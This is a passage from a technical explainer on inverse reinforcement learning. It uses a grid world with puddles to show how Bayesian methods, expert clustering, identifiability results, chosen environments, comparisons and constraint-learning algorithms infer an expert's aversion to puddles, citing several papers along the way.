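so a state with two equally good moves is worth log 2, or about 0.69, more than a state with only one. That bonus for having options makes the expert favour moves with many good routes ahead. In a world without chance, it reproduces the whole-route probabilities exactly. MLIRL's weighted average contains no such bonus, since the average of two equal values is the same value. The method is still in use: *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the same path probabilities and the same gradient.

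### Keeping every explanation in play

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids the infinite estimate by not choosing a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a typical problem contains too little information for one answer. In their example, a policy keeps circulating through three states, and the high reward could plausibly be in any of them. They begin with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions that represents what the observer believes beforehand. The demonstration turns it into a posterior, the distribution that represents what the observer should believe afterwards:

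$$P(R\mid \text{walk}) \;\propto\; P(R)\prod_{(s,a)}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

The product runs over the recorded moves, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward for taking action *a* and behaving perfectly from then on.

On map A, again without discounting, an expert in the cell left of the puddle can reach the goal in five steps by first moving up or right, or in seven by first moving left or down. Moving right adds a cost of *c*. With β = 0.5, an indifferent expert moves up 37% of the time, an expert with *c* = 3 does so 51% of the time, and no puddle cost can raise the figure above 58%. Seeing the expert move up therefore favours aversion by a factor of at most 1.58, compared with 2 for a perfect expert. The factor is smaller because a careless expert sometimes moves left or down whether or not it is averse to the puddle.

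The prior has a large influence when the evidence is this weak. If an observer starts out considering every puddle cost between 0 and 10 equally likely, the average is 5, and one dry walk on map A raises it to 5.3, using the route probabilities in the table above. If the observer allows costs of up to 100, the average goes from 50 to 50.4. One prior that Ramachandran and Amir suggest is uniform up to a largest possible reward, and here the estimate would depend almost entirely on that limit.

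They also suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior for tasks in which most states have rewards close to zero, and a Beta prior for tasks with a goal, where most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. All of these priors are continuous, so they give zero probability to a puddle and a patch of ground having exactly the same reward. An observer who uses one has therefore ruled out strict indifference before seeing the walk. To ask whether the expert is averse or indifferent, the observer has to give *c* = 0 a positive probability, as the calculations with an even prior did at the start of this section.

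A method can also use a prior implicitly. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the expert is optimal and the full policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 returns the peak of the posterior under a Laplacian prior. They recommend using the posterior mean instead, because the posterior usually has several peaks and the highest may not represent the others.

Keeping the whole distribution takes much more computation than finding one good estimate. Ramachandran and Amir's program takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It has to plan again whenever a change in the rewards changes the best policy. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real-world applications of IRL, such as route planning in Google Maps, generally learn only a single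 estimate. Their method learns a distribution over the values *Q*\* and derives the rewards from it. Going from values to rewards takes little computation, since the reward for an action is its value minus the discounted value of what comes next. It is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels, and they tested it on two Atari games.

A figure in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) shows a grid with mud, water and lava, and a learner that keeps a separate distribution over the reward of each. After seeing the expert stay dry on map A, such a learner could have a distribution over the puddle reward almost as wide as the one it started with, and a planner could take that uncertainty into account.

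### Sorting walks from two experts

If an observer has watched other people cross the same grid, the share of them who avoid puddles is a reasonable prior probability that the next person will avoid them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' second puddle experiment works this way, except that the algorithm isn't told who avoids puddles and has to infer the groups and their rewards together.

Five of the 12 walks came from the avoider and seven from the expert who ignores puddles. The algorithm, an example of expectation-maximisation, starts with random reward weights and a random share of the walks for each of five clusters. It then alternates between two calculations:

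- For each walk, it calculates the probability that the walk belongs to each cluster. This is proportional to the cluster's share times the probability of the walk under the cluster's rewards.
- For each cluster, it sets the share to the average of these probabilities over all the walks, and runs MLIRL to find new reward weights. Each walk counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the cluster.

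After ten rounds, three of the five clusters duplicated the policies of the other two. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues identified the two experts by hand. The algorithm had assigned the unambiguous walks to the right expert and divided the ambiguous ones between clusters.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues single out three walks. After the first round, the algorithm gave one of the avoider's walks a high probability of being the avoider's, and one of the other expert's walks a very low one. The third walk also came from the expert who ignores puddles, but the algorithm gave it a probability of 0.3 of being the avoider's. The researchers take this as a sign that the walk could belong to either expert.

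The figure of 0.3 is hard to read as a measure of how ambiguous the walk is. If both experts are perfect, the avoider is always at least as likely to take a given dry shortest path as the expert who ignores puddles. Since 5 of the 12 walks were the avoider's, the probability that this one was too should be at least 5/12, or 0.42. With map A's ratio of 2.06, it would be 0.60. A lower value is possible after one round because the clusters started out random and were still forming. The algorithm correctly favoured the expert who ignores puddles, but the dry path was not evidence for that expert.

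Vroman notes that expectation-maximisation can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The approach also needs a maximum number of clusters in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) removes this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior that lets the number of clusters grow with the data. It also explains why the walks should be separated, since one reward function fitted to a mixed group is an average that represents none of its members. On the puddle grid, pooling the 12 walks would suggest a single expert who mildly dislikes puddles.

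Vroman tested the effect of fitting one reward function to different kinds of driver. In a driving simulator, a person imitated four kinds, three times each. The goal was to learn to drive well by the standards of one of them, who avoids collisions but doesn't mind leaving the road. The policy learned by fitting a single reward function to all 12 drives earned 1.45 less reward than that driver's own policy, while clustering the drives with MLIRL reduced the shortfall to 0.32. But clustering with some of the other learning methods did worse than the single reward function, with shortfalls of up to 1.78.

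## What further evidence would settle the question?

The easiest evidence to get is another walk by the same expert on the same map. On map A, repeated walks settle the question quickly if the expert chooses anew among the shortest routes each time. Each walk that avoids the puddles then multiplies the odds of aversion by 2.06, so five in a row multiply them by 37. If the expert always acts optimally, a single walk through a puddle rules aversion out.

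Repeated walks are much weaker evidence if the expert has habits. Someone who once happened on a dry route and has taken it ever since provides only as much evidence as a single walk. Even a thousand dry walks, with the route chosen anew each time, would not show how large *c* is. On map B, where a perfect expert never leaves the direct row, further walks add no evidence.

A noisily optimal expert does sometimes leave the row on map B. Suppose it chooses among whole routes with β = 3, so that each extra step makes a route about 20 times less likely. The total reward for a six-step route through the puddle is 2 + *c* lower than for the direct path, so the odds of taking it instead are *e*^(−3(2 + *c*)). For every thousand direct walks, the expert takes this route about 2.5 times on average if *c* = 0, and 0.12 times if *c* = 1. Nine six-step routes pass through the puddle, so together they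 account for about 22 walks if *c* = 0 and 1.1 if *c* = 1.

An observer who sees only dry walks on map B therefore needs a great many of them to reach a likelihood ratio of 50:

| Favoured puddle cost | Compared with | Dry walks needed |
|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | *c* = 0 | about 200 |
| *c* = 3 | *c* = 1 | about 3,700 |
| *c* = 5 | *c* = 3 | about 1.5 million |

The numbers grow so fast because the observer measures the dislike from wet walks, which become rarer as the dislike grows. The observer doesn't have to know β in advance, because Map B also has 22 dry six-step routes, and how often the expert takes them is enough to work out β. Each wet six-step route is *e*^(−β*c*) times as likely as each dry one, so the observer can then work out *c* from their relative frequency.

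Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly such estimates improve when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of walks, so four times as many walks halve the typical error. But the guarantee applies only once *n* is large enough, and the *n* required depends on how strongly the least influential weight affects behaviour. For the puddle cost, that effect is proportional to the variance in the number of puddle cells the expert enters per walk. On map B this variance is close to zero, so the guarantee applies only after very many walks.

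### What a noisy expert's policy leaves open

Even complete knowledge of a noisily optimal expert's policy leaves potential shaping open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits the policy. Choose any number *v*(*s*) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces the expert's policy π and makes *v*(*s*) the value of each state:

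$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(s,a) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,v(s').$$

The value of a state here includes the expert's bonus for having options. The terms with *v* are the potential shaping, and the policy doesn't restrict them.

Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting unknowns. If each of the 24 cells besides the goal has a separate reward for each of four moves, there are 96 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in a cell add up to one, so the policy contains only 72 independent numbers. The 24 missing numbers are the values of the cells.

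The observer can still calculate *c* in the simplified walk, because shaping doesn't change the difference in total reward between two routes with the same start and end. For a dry route and an equally long route through one puddle, that difference is *c*, so

$$c = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(\text{dry route})}{P(\text{wet route})}.$$

With β = 3, an expert who takes the dry route 20 times as often as the wet one has a puddle penalty of about 1.

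Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to infinite sets of states and actions. They show that the reward can also take any value for state-action pairs that the expert reaches with probability zero, which Skalse and colleagues had already proved for finite environments. On a finite grid, a noisily optimal expert tries every available move sooner or later, so this only affects places the expert cannot get to, such as a puddle behind a closed wall, and not a puddle it merely hasn't entered yet.

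If the reward depends only on the cell, a single noisy expert can be enough to determine it up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for environments where moves have no randomness. Two cells are linked if the walker can reach either of them in one step from the same cell, and the reward is identifiable if such links connect all the cells.

A grid on which every move changes the walker's cell fails this test. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every step leads to a cell of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. A bonus on every white cell and an equal penalty on every black one would change the totals of all routes to the goal by the same amount, so the expert would behave the same way. If the walker can bump into the outer wall and stay put, the two colours become linked and this ambiguity disappears. The observer can infer the puddle penalty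 either way, by comparing a puddle with dry cells of the same colour.

### Changing the map

Moving the puddle onto the direct path distinguishes between values of *c* in far fewer walks than waiting for the expert to make mistakes. On map C, a noisily optimal expert with β = 3 stays dry on about 2% of walks if *c* = 0, 28% if *c* = 1 and 99% if *c* = 3. If *c* is really 1, it takes about eight walks on average to favour *c* = 1 over *c* = 0 by 50 to 1, compared with 200 on map B. If *c* is really 3, it takes three or four walks to favour *c* = 3 over *c* = 1 by the same margin, compared with 3,700 on map B.

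With a perfect expert, every map of this type splits the possible range of *c* in two. As before, the dividing value is the number of extra steps in the dry detour divided by the number of puddle cells on the direct path. One way to build such maps is to put a wall across the grid with two gaps, a flooded one on the direct path and a dry one some rows away. Each row between the gaps adds two steps to the detour, and a thicker wall adds puddle cells to the direct path.

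Suppose the observer knows that *c* is between 0 and 8, and the true value is 2.7. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time gives:

| Puddle cells on the direct path | Extra steps to stay dry | Dividing value of *c* | Expert's choice | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | wades | 0 to 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | goes around | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | wades | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | goes around | 2.5 to 3 |
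| 8 | 22 | 2.75 | wades | 2.5 to 2.75 |

Five maps narrow the range from a width of 8 to 0.25, and each further map would halve it again. If the expert still goes around when the dividing value is 8, the observer can keep doubling the detour until the expert wades.

This method can prove aversion but not indifference, because the upper limit on *c* stays above zero however many maps the observer tries. To rule out aversion, the observer must see the expert take a wet route on a map like A, where that route is exactly as short as the dry ones.

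### Which environments to choose

Amin and Singh prove that a similar search works for almost any reward function, provided the observer can build any environment out of the same states. Their algorithm first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. It pairs the states and lets the agent stay in a state or switch to its partner. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament. With 25 cells, it takes five rounds to find the best cell and five more to find the worst.

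Every other state then offers a choice between staying put and a lottery. The lottery leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α, and there is no way back from either. The value of α at which the agent switches between the two options determines the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each environment halves the range of α for all these states at once, so seven environments narrow every reward to a range of width 1/128. The 25 cells therefore need 17 environments in total. In general, the number grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

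On this scale, with the puddle at 0 and the goal at 1, dry ground is worth *c*/(1 + *c*). An expert with *c* = 3 would accept the lottery only if the chance of ending up in the puddle for good were below one in four. An expert who is indifferent between dry ground and puddles values both at 0, so they would accept the lottery if it gave any chance of reaching the goal.

The proof assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, that its whole policy is visible in every environment, and that the reward depends only on the state and is not constant. Amin and Singh consider complete control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can choose only from a limited set. Their greedy algorithm picks the environment that is certain to rule out the largest volume of reward functions, whatever the agent does. They prove that the algorithm needs only a logarithmic factor more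 environments than the best possible strategy.

Simulations tested this on 10-by-10 mazes, where the observer could only add and remove walls. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. The error was the largest mistake about any cell's reward. Even the best method that used a single maze had an error above 5. After 25 mazes, the better of two methods that chose mazes at random still had an error of 0.97, which is almost enough to miss one of the smaller rewards completely. The greedy algorithm reached that error after only 16 mazes and had reduced it to 0.27 after 25.

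Another option is to keep the map and choose where the expert starts. On map C, starting the expert just left of the puddle forces a choice between wading and a longer way around. No starting cell on map B forces that choice. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) choose starting points for a noisy expert. Their method selects the demonstration expected to most reduce uncertainty about how much worse the machine's policy is than the best one. It would therefore not use demonstrations to measure a puddle penalty that doesn't affect the machine's route.

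In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh study a machine that acts for a person in one task after another. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only when the machine does worse than they would have. A machine that assumed the person was indifferent to puddles would walk straight through the one on map C, and a person with *c* = 3 would correct it. On map B it would never need correcting. Cao and colleagues note that, in both *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and Amin and Singh's paper, suitably chosen environments determine a reward on states up to scale and an added constant.

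### Two experts with the same tastes

An observer who cannot change the environment may still be able to find two experts who share the same reward but have different discount factors or act in environments that respond differently to their actions. Cao and colleagues prove that two such experts, if their choices are noisy, are usually enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, even when every action in every state can have its own reward.

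The reason is that shaping depends on the environment. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification still fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same wrong reward. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if this can happen only in the trivial case where the potentials are constant.

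Comparing perfect experts with different discount factors can help too. Suppose two experts have the same *c*, but one doesn't discount and the other has γ = 0.9. On map C, the first wades if *c* is below 2, but the second wades only if *c* is below about 1.39. If the first wades and the second goes around, *c* must be between about 1.39 and 2. The inference fails if the second expert dislikes puddles more than the first.

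*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of this condition that a computer can check. It uses a matrix built from the two experts' transition probabilities and discount factors. With |*S*| states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2|*S*| − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and the 2|*S*| unknowns are the values of each state for each expert.

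They tried this on a grid of 100 cells where some moves went to a random neighbouring cell. Observing one expert with 40% random moves and another with 20% was enough. Observing two experts on the same grid with different discount factors was also enough. This agrees with the chessboard argument, since their walkers stay put when they try to leave the grid.

A rank can be misleading if the transition probabilities are only estimates. Two almost identical environments may pass the rank test, but small errors in the data then cause large errors in the inferred reward. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a test with a safety margin that depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

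Some rewards cannot be identified however many experts the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, which changes independently of the agent's actions. In their example, wind pushes the walker around a grid, and the state includes the wind's direction. Similarly, if the walker on a puddle grid hated rain, its route would not show it, because no route makes the rain stop. For the same reason, an observer who doesn't know about this dislike may still predict the walker's route correctly. In the wind example, once four experts had been observed in different winds, further experts added nothing, and a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new distribution of winds.

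Knowing which features matter to the expert removes much of this ambiguity. In a model of a company's investments with 400 states, observing two experts was not enough to identify a general reward function, because the relevant matrix had rank 552 and identification required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, observing the same two experts was enough to identify it exactly. Treating the reward in the puddle problem as three weights, for ground, puddle and goal, simplifies the problem in the same way, provided nothing else matters to the expert.

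Assuming that one explanation is simpler than another gives weaker support. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, and may do so because it likes B or because it dislikes A. Among the rewards consistent with the behaviour, the paper looks for one that changes as rarely as possible over time, or one that needs as few features as possible. For a dry walk on map A, a preference for few features would favour indifference to puddles, since ground and puddles could then share one weight. Ng and Russell's rule of separating the expert's actions from the alternatives favoured aversion to puddles on the same map, but neither preference adds evidence about the expert.

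### Comparisons, failures and traces

The observer can also ask the expert to compare walks. On map B, a perfect expert never demonstrates a six-step walk, but can still say whether a dry one is better than one through the puddle. If the expert prefers the dry one, *c* is above zero. Asking whether a wet six-step walk is better than a dry eight-step walk then shows whether *c* is below 2. The observer can carry out the whole bisection with such questions, without any new maps.

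Skalse and colleagues analyse two kinds of comparison. An error-free judge always prefers the path with the higher total reward. A noisy judge, like the noisily optimal expert, picks the better path with a probability that rises with the difference in reward. The noisy judge can provide more information. On map C, an error-free judge chooses the same route whether *c* is 2.5 or 3. A noisy judge with β = 3 picks the detour 82% of the time when *c* = 2.5 and 95% of the time when *c* = 3, so *c* can be estimated from how often the judge makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A person who makes mistakes for other reasons, such as boredom, would produce a wrong estimate of *c*.

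Failed demonstrations work like comparisons, except that the observer has to guess what made them failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, look for behaviour whose feature totals match those of the successful demonstrations and differ from those of the failed ones. Suppose an expert on map A labels an 8-step walk through the puddle a failure and an 8-step dry walk a success. If "failure" means a lower total reward, *c* must be above zero. But if the failed walk had ten steps, its length alone could explain the label, and the comparison would show only that *c* is above −2. Failures are therefore most useful when they are as good as the successes in every respect except the puddle.

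Even without a recorded demonstration, the state of a place where someone has been living can be evidence of their preferences. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an unbroken vase standing where people would naturally walk, which suggests that they have been going around it. The paper's algorithm considers the histories that could have led to the present state and favours rewards that make that state likely.

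A puddle can provide such evidence only if wading leaves a trace. Suppose wading muddies the water for days, and the puddle on map A is clear. If the expert has crossed the map five times since the last rain, choosing the route afresh each time, the clear water is as informative as five recorded dry walks and multiplies the odds of aversion by 37. If nobody has crossed, the clear water is no evidence either way. The observer therefore needs to know roughly how many times the expert could have waded through the puddle.

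### When the remaining ambiguity does no harm

Skalse and colleagues compare sources of evidence by the reward functions each one cannot tell apart, even with unlimited data. They treat a source as a function *f* that turns the true reward into data, such as a policy or a ranking of paths. What the machine wants to compute, such as the best policy on a new map, is another function *g*. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if

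$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\;g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂. In words, any two rewards that fit the data equally well must also lead to the same result.

Their theorems cover demonstrations and comparisons in any finite environment. The last column below applies them to map B in the simplified walk, where β is known and only *c* is unknown.

| Unlimited data from | What stays unknown in general | On map B |
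|---|---|---|
| A perfect expert's walks | everything except which actions are best where the expert goes | *c* ≥ −2 |
| A noisy expert's walks | potential shaping, unreachable moves, and how a move's average reward is divided among its outcomes | *c* exactly |
| Error-free comparisons of whole paths | at least the scale, potential shaping and unreachable moves | *c* to any precision |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths | potential shaping and unreachable moves | *c* exactly |
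| Noisy comparisons of any parts of paths | only impossible moves | *c* exactly |

When comparing whole paths, the potential must be the same in every starting state, or it would change the ranking of paths that start in different states. The scale of the reward is not a problem on map B because the penalty for each step fixes the unit.

The condition shows that ambiguity can matter even on the map where the observer collected the data. Suppose a perfect expert demonstrates one dry walk, and a machine must then plan its own route. On map B, the machine walks straight along the row whether it plans with *c* = 0 or *c* = 3, so the ambiguity is harmless. On map A, a machine that plans with *c* = 0 may choose a wet route, which an averse expert would never take. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem on optimal policies by assuming that the expert takes each of the best actions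 some of the time. Under that assumption, an expert who never enters the puddle on map A cannot be indifferent.

Most of the data sources studied determine the reward well enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Error-free comparisons are an exception when actions have uncertain outcomes. If we know only that an expert prefers a dry path to a muddy one, and a muddy one to a flooded one, we can't tell whether the expert would risk the flood for a chance of staying dry, because that depends on how strong each preference is.

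Guarantees for a new environment are much harder to get. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that can depend on both the state where an action starts and the state it leads to. A demonstration then determines at most the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes. If the probabilities of those outcomes change, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average for that action. Suppose a wall on the puddle grid comes down. Nobody could step across it before, so the old demonstrations don't constrain the reward for doing so. A learner that gives each kind of cell a single reward avoids this problem, because it treats the new step like any other step onto ground or into a puddle.

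Combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each excludes rewards that the other allows. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general, but they find that most sources leave similar ambiguity about the reward in a fixed environment. They suggest collecting data from several environments instead.

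## What if puddles are forbidden rather than disliked?

The puddle cost *c* describes a dislike that a large enough saving can outweigh. The expert may instead follow a rule never to enter a puddle, however long the way around. Researchers call such a rule a constraint, a term that also covers things the expert is unable to do. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. The paper's model treats both limits as constraints.

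*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) puts penalties and bans into one framework. Each violation adds a penalty to the path's total. A hard constraint requires that total to be zero. A soft constraint sets no limit, but the expert tries to keep the total low, like a driver who breaks the speed limit only in an emergency.

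The table shows what three experts would do if the direct path crossed one puddle cell and the goal were worth the trip.

| Extra steps needed to stay dry | *c* = 3 | *c* = 50 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | goes around | goes around | goes around |
| 10 | wades | goes around | goes around |
| 100 | wades | wades | goes around |
| No dry route exists | wades | wades | stays at the start |

A dry path never gives an upper limit on *c*, so we can't use one to distinguish a high penalty from a ban. If the expert makes no mistakes, a single walk through a puddle rules out a ban.

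If moves can fail, the risks the expert takes also help show whether puddles are forbidden or just disliked. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a standard form of constraint that must hold with probability 1. An expert who obeys it accepts no risk of slipping into the puddle, whereas an expert with *c* = 50 would accept a risk of up to 4% to save two steps.

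### Cheaper paths the expert didn't take

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) want robots to learn constraints because some outcomes, such as a car crash, should never be traded off against other goals. They also describe the puddle ambiguity in general terms. If a learner represents a constraint as a penalty, it becomes unclear whether the expert moved in a certain way to avoid the penalty, to lower the path's true cost, or both.

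Their solution is to assume that the learner already knows the ordinary cost, such as path length. Any cheaper path that was physically possible must then break the unknown constraint, or the expert would have taken it. (The expert must also have known about the cheaper path, an assumption that Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) drop in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*.)

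Chou and colleagues turn this argument into an integer program, a search for whole numbers that satisfy a list of conditions. Each cell *z* has an unknown *O*(*z*), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. Every demonstration gives a condition of the first kind below, and every cheaper path gives one of the second kind:

$$\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{expert's path}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z\,\in\,\text{cheaper path}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

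Suppose the expert on map C steps right, passes above the puddle and comes back down to the row. The straight path is two steps shorter, and the puddle is the only cell on it that the expert didn't enter, so the puddle must be forbidden. If the expert had gone up at the start and down only at the end, three cells of the straight path would be unvisited. The program would then show only that at least one of them is forbidden.

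When puddles could have any penalty, the same detour showed only that *c* ≥ 2. The stronger conclusion, that puddles are forbidden, depends on assuming that the known penalties cover everything the expert cares about except outright bans. That assumption rules out an expert who would take at most two or three extra steps to stay dry.

A lower-cost path through three cells the expert never visited rules out only the sets of forbidden cells that contain none of the three, which is one in eight of the possible sets. A lower-cost path through just one such cell rules out half. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of the expert's path fixed and look for lower-cost replacements for a short piece of it. In continuous spaces, they find these by random sampling.

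The method can also allow for an imperfect expert. If the expert's path may be up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest permitted path, the learner divides its length by 1 + δ and uses only paths shorter than the result as evidence. On map C, δ = 0.5 lowers the limit to four steps. The straight path isn't shorter than that, so the detour no longer proves that anything is forbidden.

Chou and colleagues tested the idea on a five-by-five grid that allows diagonal moves. The forbidden cells form a U, and four demonstrations take the shortest allowed paths. Before the first demonstration, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible forbidden sets. The table shows how many remain.

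| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the expert's paths | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using cheaper paths as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The 256 sets are all the ways to allow or forbid the eight cells that no demonstration entered. The expert didn't take the paths with higher reward, which proves that six of these cells are forbidden and that at least one of the other two is. That leaves three sets, which forbid the first of those two cells, the second or both. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because no start and goal have a higher-reward path through only one of the two.

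### What even a perfect expert can't teach

Chou and colleagues prove a general limit on what this method can learn. To show that a particular cell is forbidden, the learner needs a path that has a higher total reward than the demonstrated one and on which every other cell is known to be safe. The cells just before and after the forbidden one are then safe, so the learner can only prove that cells in the outermost layer of a forbidden region, one step deep, are forbidden. If puddles fill the central three-by-three block of map A, no number of demonstrations will prove that the centre cell is forbidden. For continuous paths, the layer shrinks to the region's boundary.

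Much of the outer layer can also stay unproven when the expert minimizes path length. A straight stretch of the expert's path is already the shortest route between its ends, so there is no shorter alternative to learn from. Long straight edges of an obstacle cause a similar problem, because no shorter path there enters just one obstacle cell.

On a grid that allows moves in only four directions, even a staircase can be a shortest path. The dry walks on maps A and B are both shortest paths, so with this method the learner can't infer anything about the puddle from them, however many times the expert repeats them. The learner needs a demonstration with the puddle between the start and the goal, as on map C. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) finds that existing methods may need a great many demonstrations, and develops a way to choose which ones to request.

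A constraint on a feature can cover more than the outer layer. In another of Chou and colleagues' tests, a robot crosses hilly ground and must avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner was given the slope everywhere and recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. Similarly, if the learner assumes that any rule applies to all puddles, the detour on map C is enough to infer that every puddle on every map is forbidden.

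### Ruling out the most probable paths

Chou and colleagues use only paths that are strictly cheaper than the expert's, so they ignore the equally good wet routes that the expert passed up. Scobee and Sastry use these too. They assume a noisily optimal expert who chooses among whole paths, and they also take the reward function as known. If *Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*^*R*(ζ) over all paths ζ that a constraint *C* allows, a demonstrated path that obeys *C* has probability

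$$P(\zeta\mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z(C)}.$$

The numerator is fixed, so the demonstrations are most probable when *Z*(*C*) is as small as possible. The best constraint therefore rules out paths with the greatest total probability without ruling out any demonstration. On map A this again means counting routes, and banning the puddle removes 36 of the 70 shortest ones.

Their algorithm adds one constraint at a time, each banning a single cell, action or feature. It stops when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their main tests. A constraint that rules out a share *p* of the remaining probability improves the fit by −log(1 − *p*), so it has to rule out at least about 9.5% for the algorithm to add it.

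The test used a nine-by-nine grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The expert travels from the bottom left to the bottom right corner and can also move diagonally. The constraints the algorithm found were all real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An expert heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations is not surprising.

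A ban on a puddle beside the expert's path can go undetected for the same reason. With β = 3 on map B, only about 2% of an indifferent expert's walks go through the puddle, so a ban would rule out too few walks to pass the threshold. More dry walks wouldn't change this, because the measure of fit doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The likelihood ratio, however, would favour a ban over indifference by 50 to 1 after about 190 dry walks.

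Scobee and Sastry also divided a floor into cells one foot square and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They first estimated the volunteers' ordinary preferences from walks without the obstacle. The algorithm then found the obstacle in the middle. It didn't mark every cell of the obstacle, but the cells it marked made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three safe cells outside the obstacle. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more such errors.

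These errors arise because banning any unvisited cell makes the demonstrations at least as probable as before. Suppose the expert on map A walks along the bottom edge and then up the right edge. The puddle is on 36 of the 70 shortest routes, but the dry cell diagonally next to the start is on 40. An algorithm that considers only shortest routes and can ban any cell would therefore ban that dry cell, or its counterpart next to the goal, before the puddle. With no limit on bans, it would go on to ban, in each cell, every action the expert didn't take there, because the demonstrations are most probable when almost nothing else is possible.

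Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to prevent this. A researcher can restrict the search to a list of plausible constraints, penalise large sets of constraints, or stop early, as their algorithm does. On the puddle grid, allowing only bans on whole features would remove the problem of the dry cell. But the researcher would then have decided in advance that puddles are something an expert might avoid.

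### Constraints with a price

Later work allows violations. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, start from a known reward and learn a penalty to subtract from it. In their grids, an ordinary step lowers the total reward by 4 and a violation lowers it by 50, so one violation is as bad as 12.5 extra steps.

To compare their results with methods that learn bans, they convert each penalty *r* into a probability that the move is forbidden:

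$$P(\text{forbidden}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where σ measures the typical spread of the rewards. They get good results when they treat anything with a probability of at least 0.6 as a ban, which corresponds to a penalty of about 1.4σ. The formula gives a move with no penalty at all a probability of 0.27, so the number is better read as a measure of the penalty's size than as the chance that the expert obeys a ban.

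Because the penalties belong to features such as colours, a learner can reuse them on a new grid. In 50 trials with random layouts, a learner that started with penalties from an earlier grid earned more reward and learned faster than one that started from nothing. But this method also misses rules that don't affect any reasonable path. Glazier and colleagues didn't count these misses as errors in their 2022 tests, because the demonstrations may contain little or no information about those rules.

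### Does a learned ban hold elsewhere?

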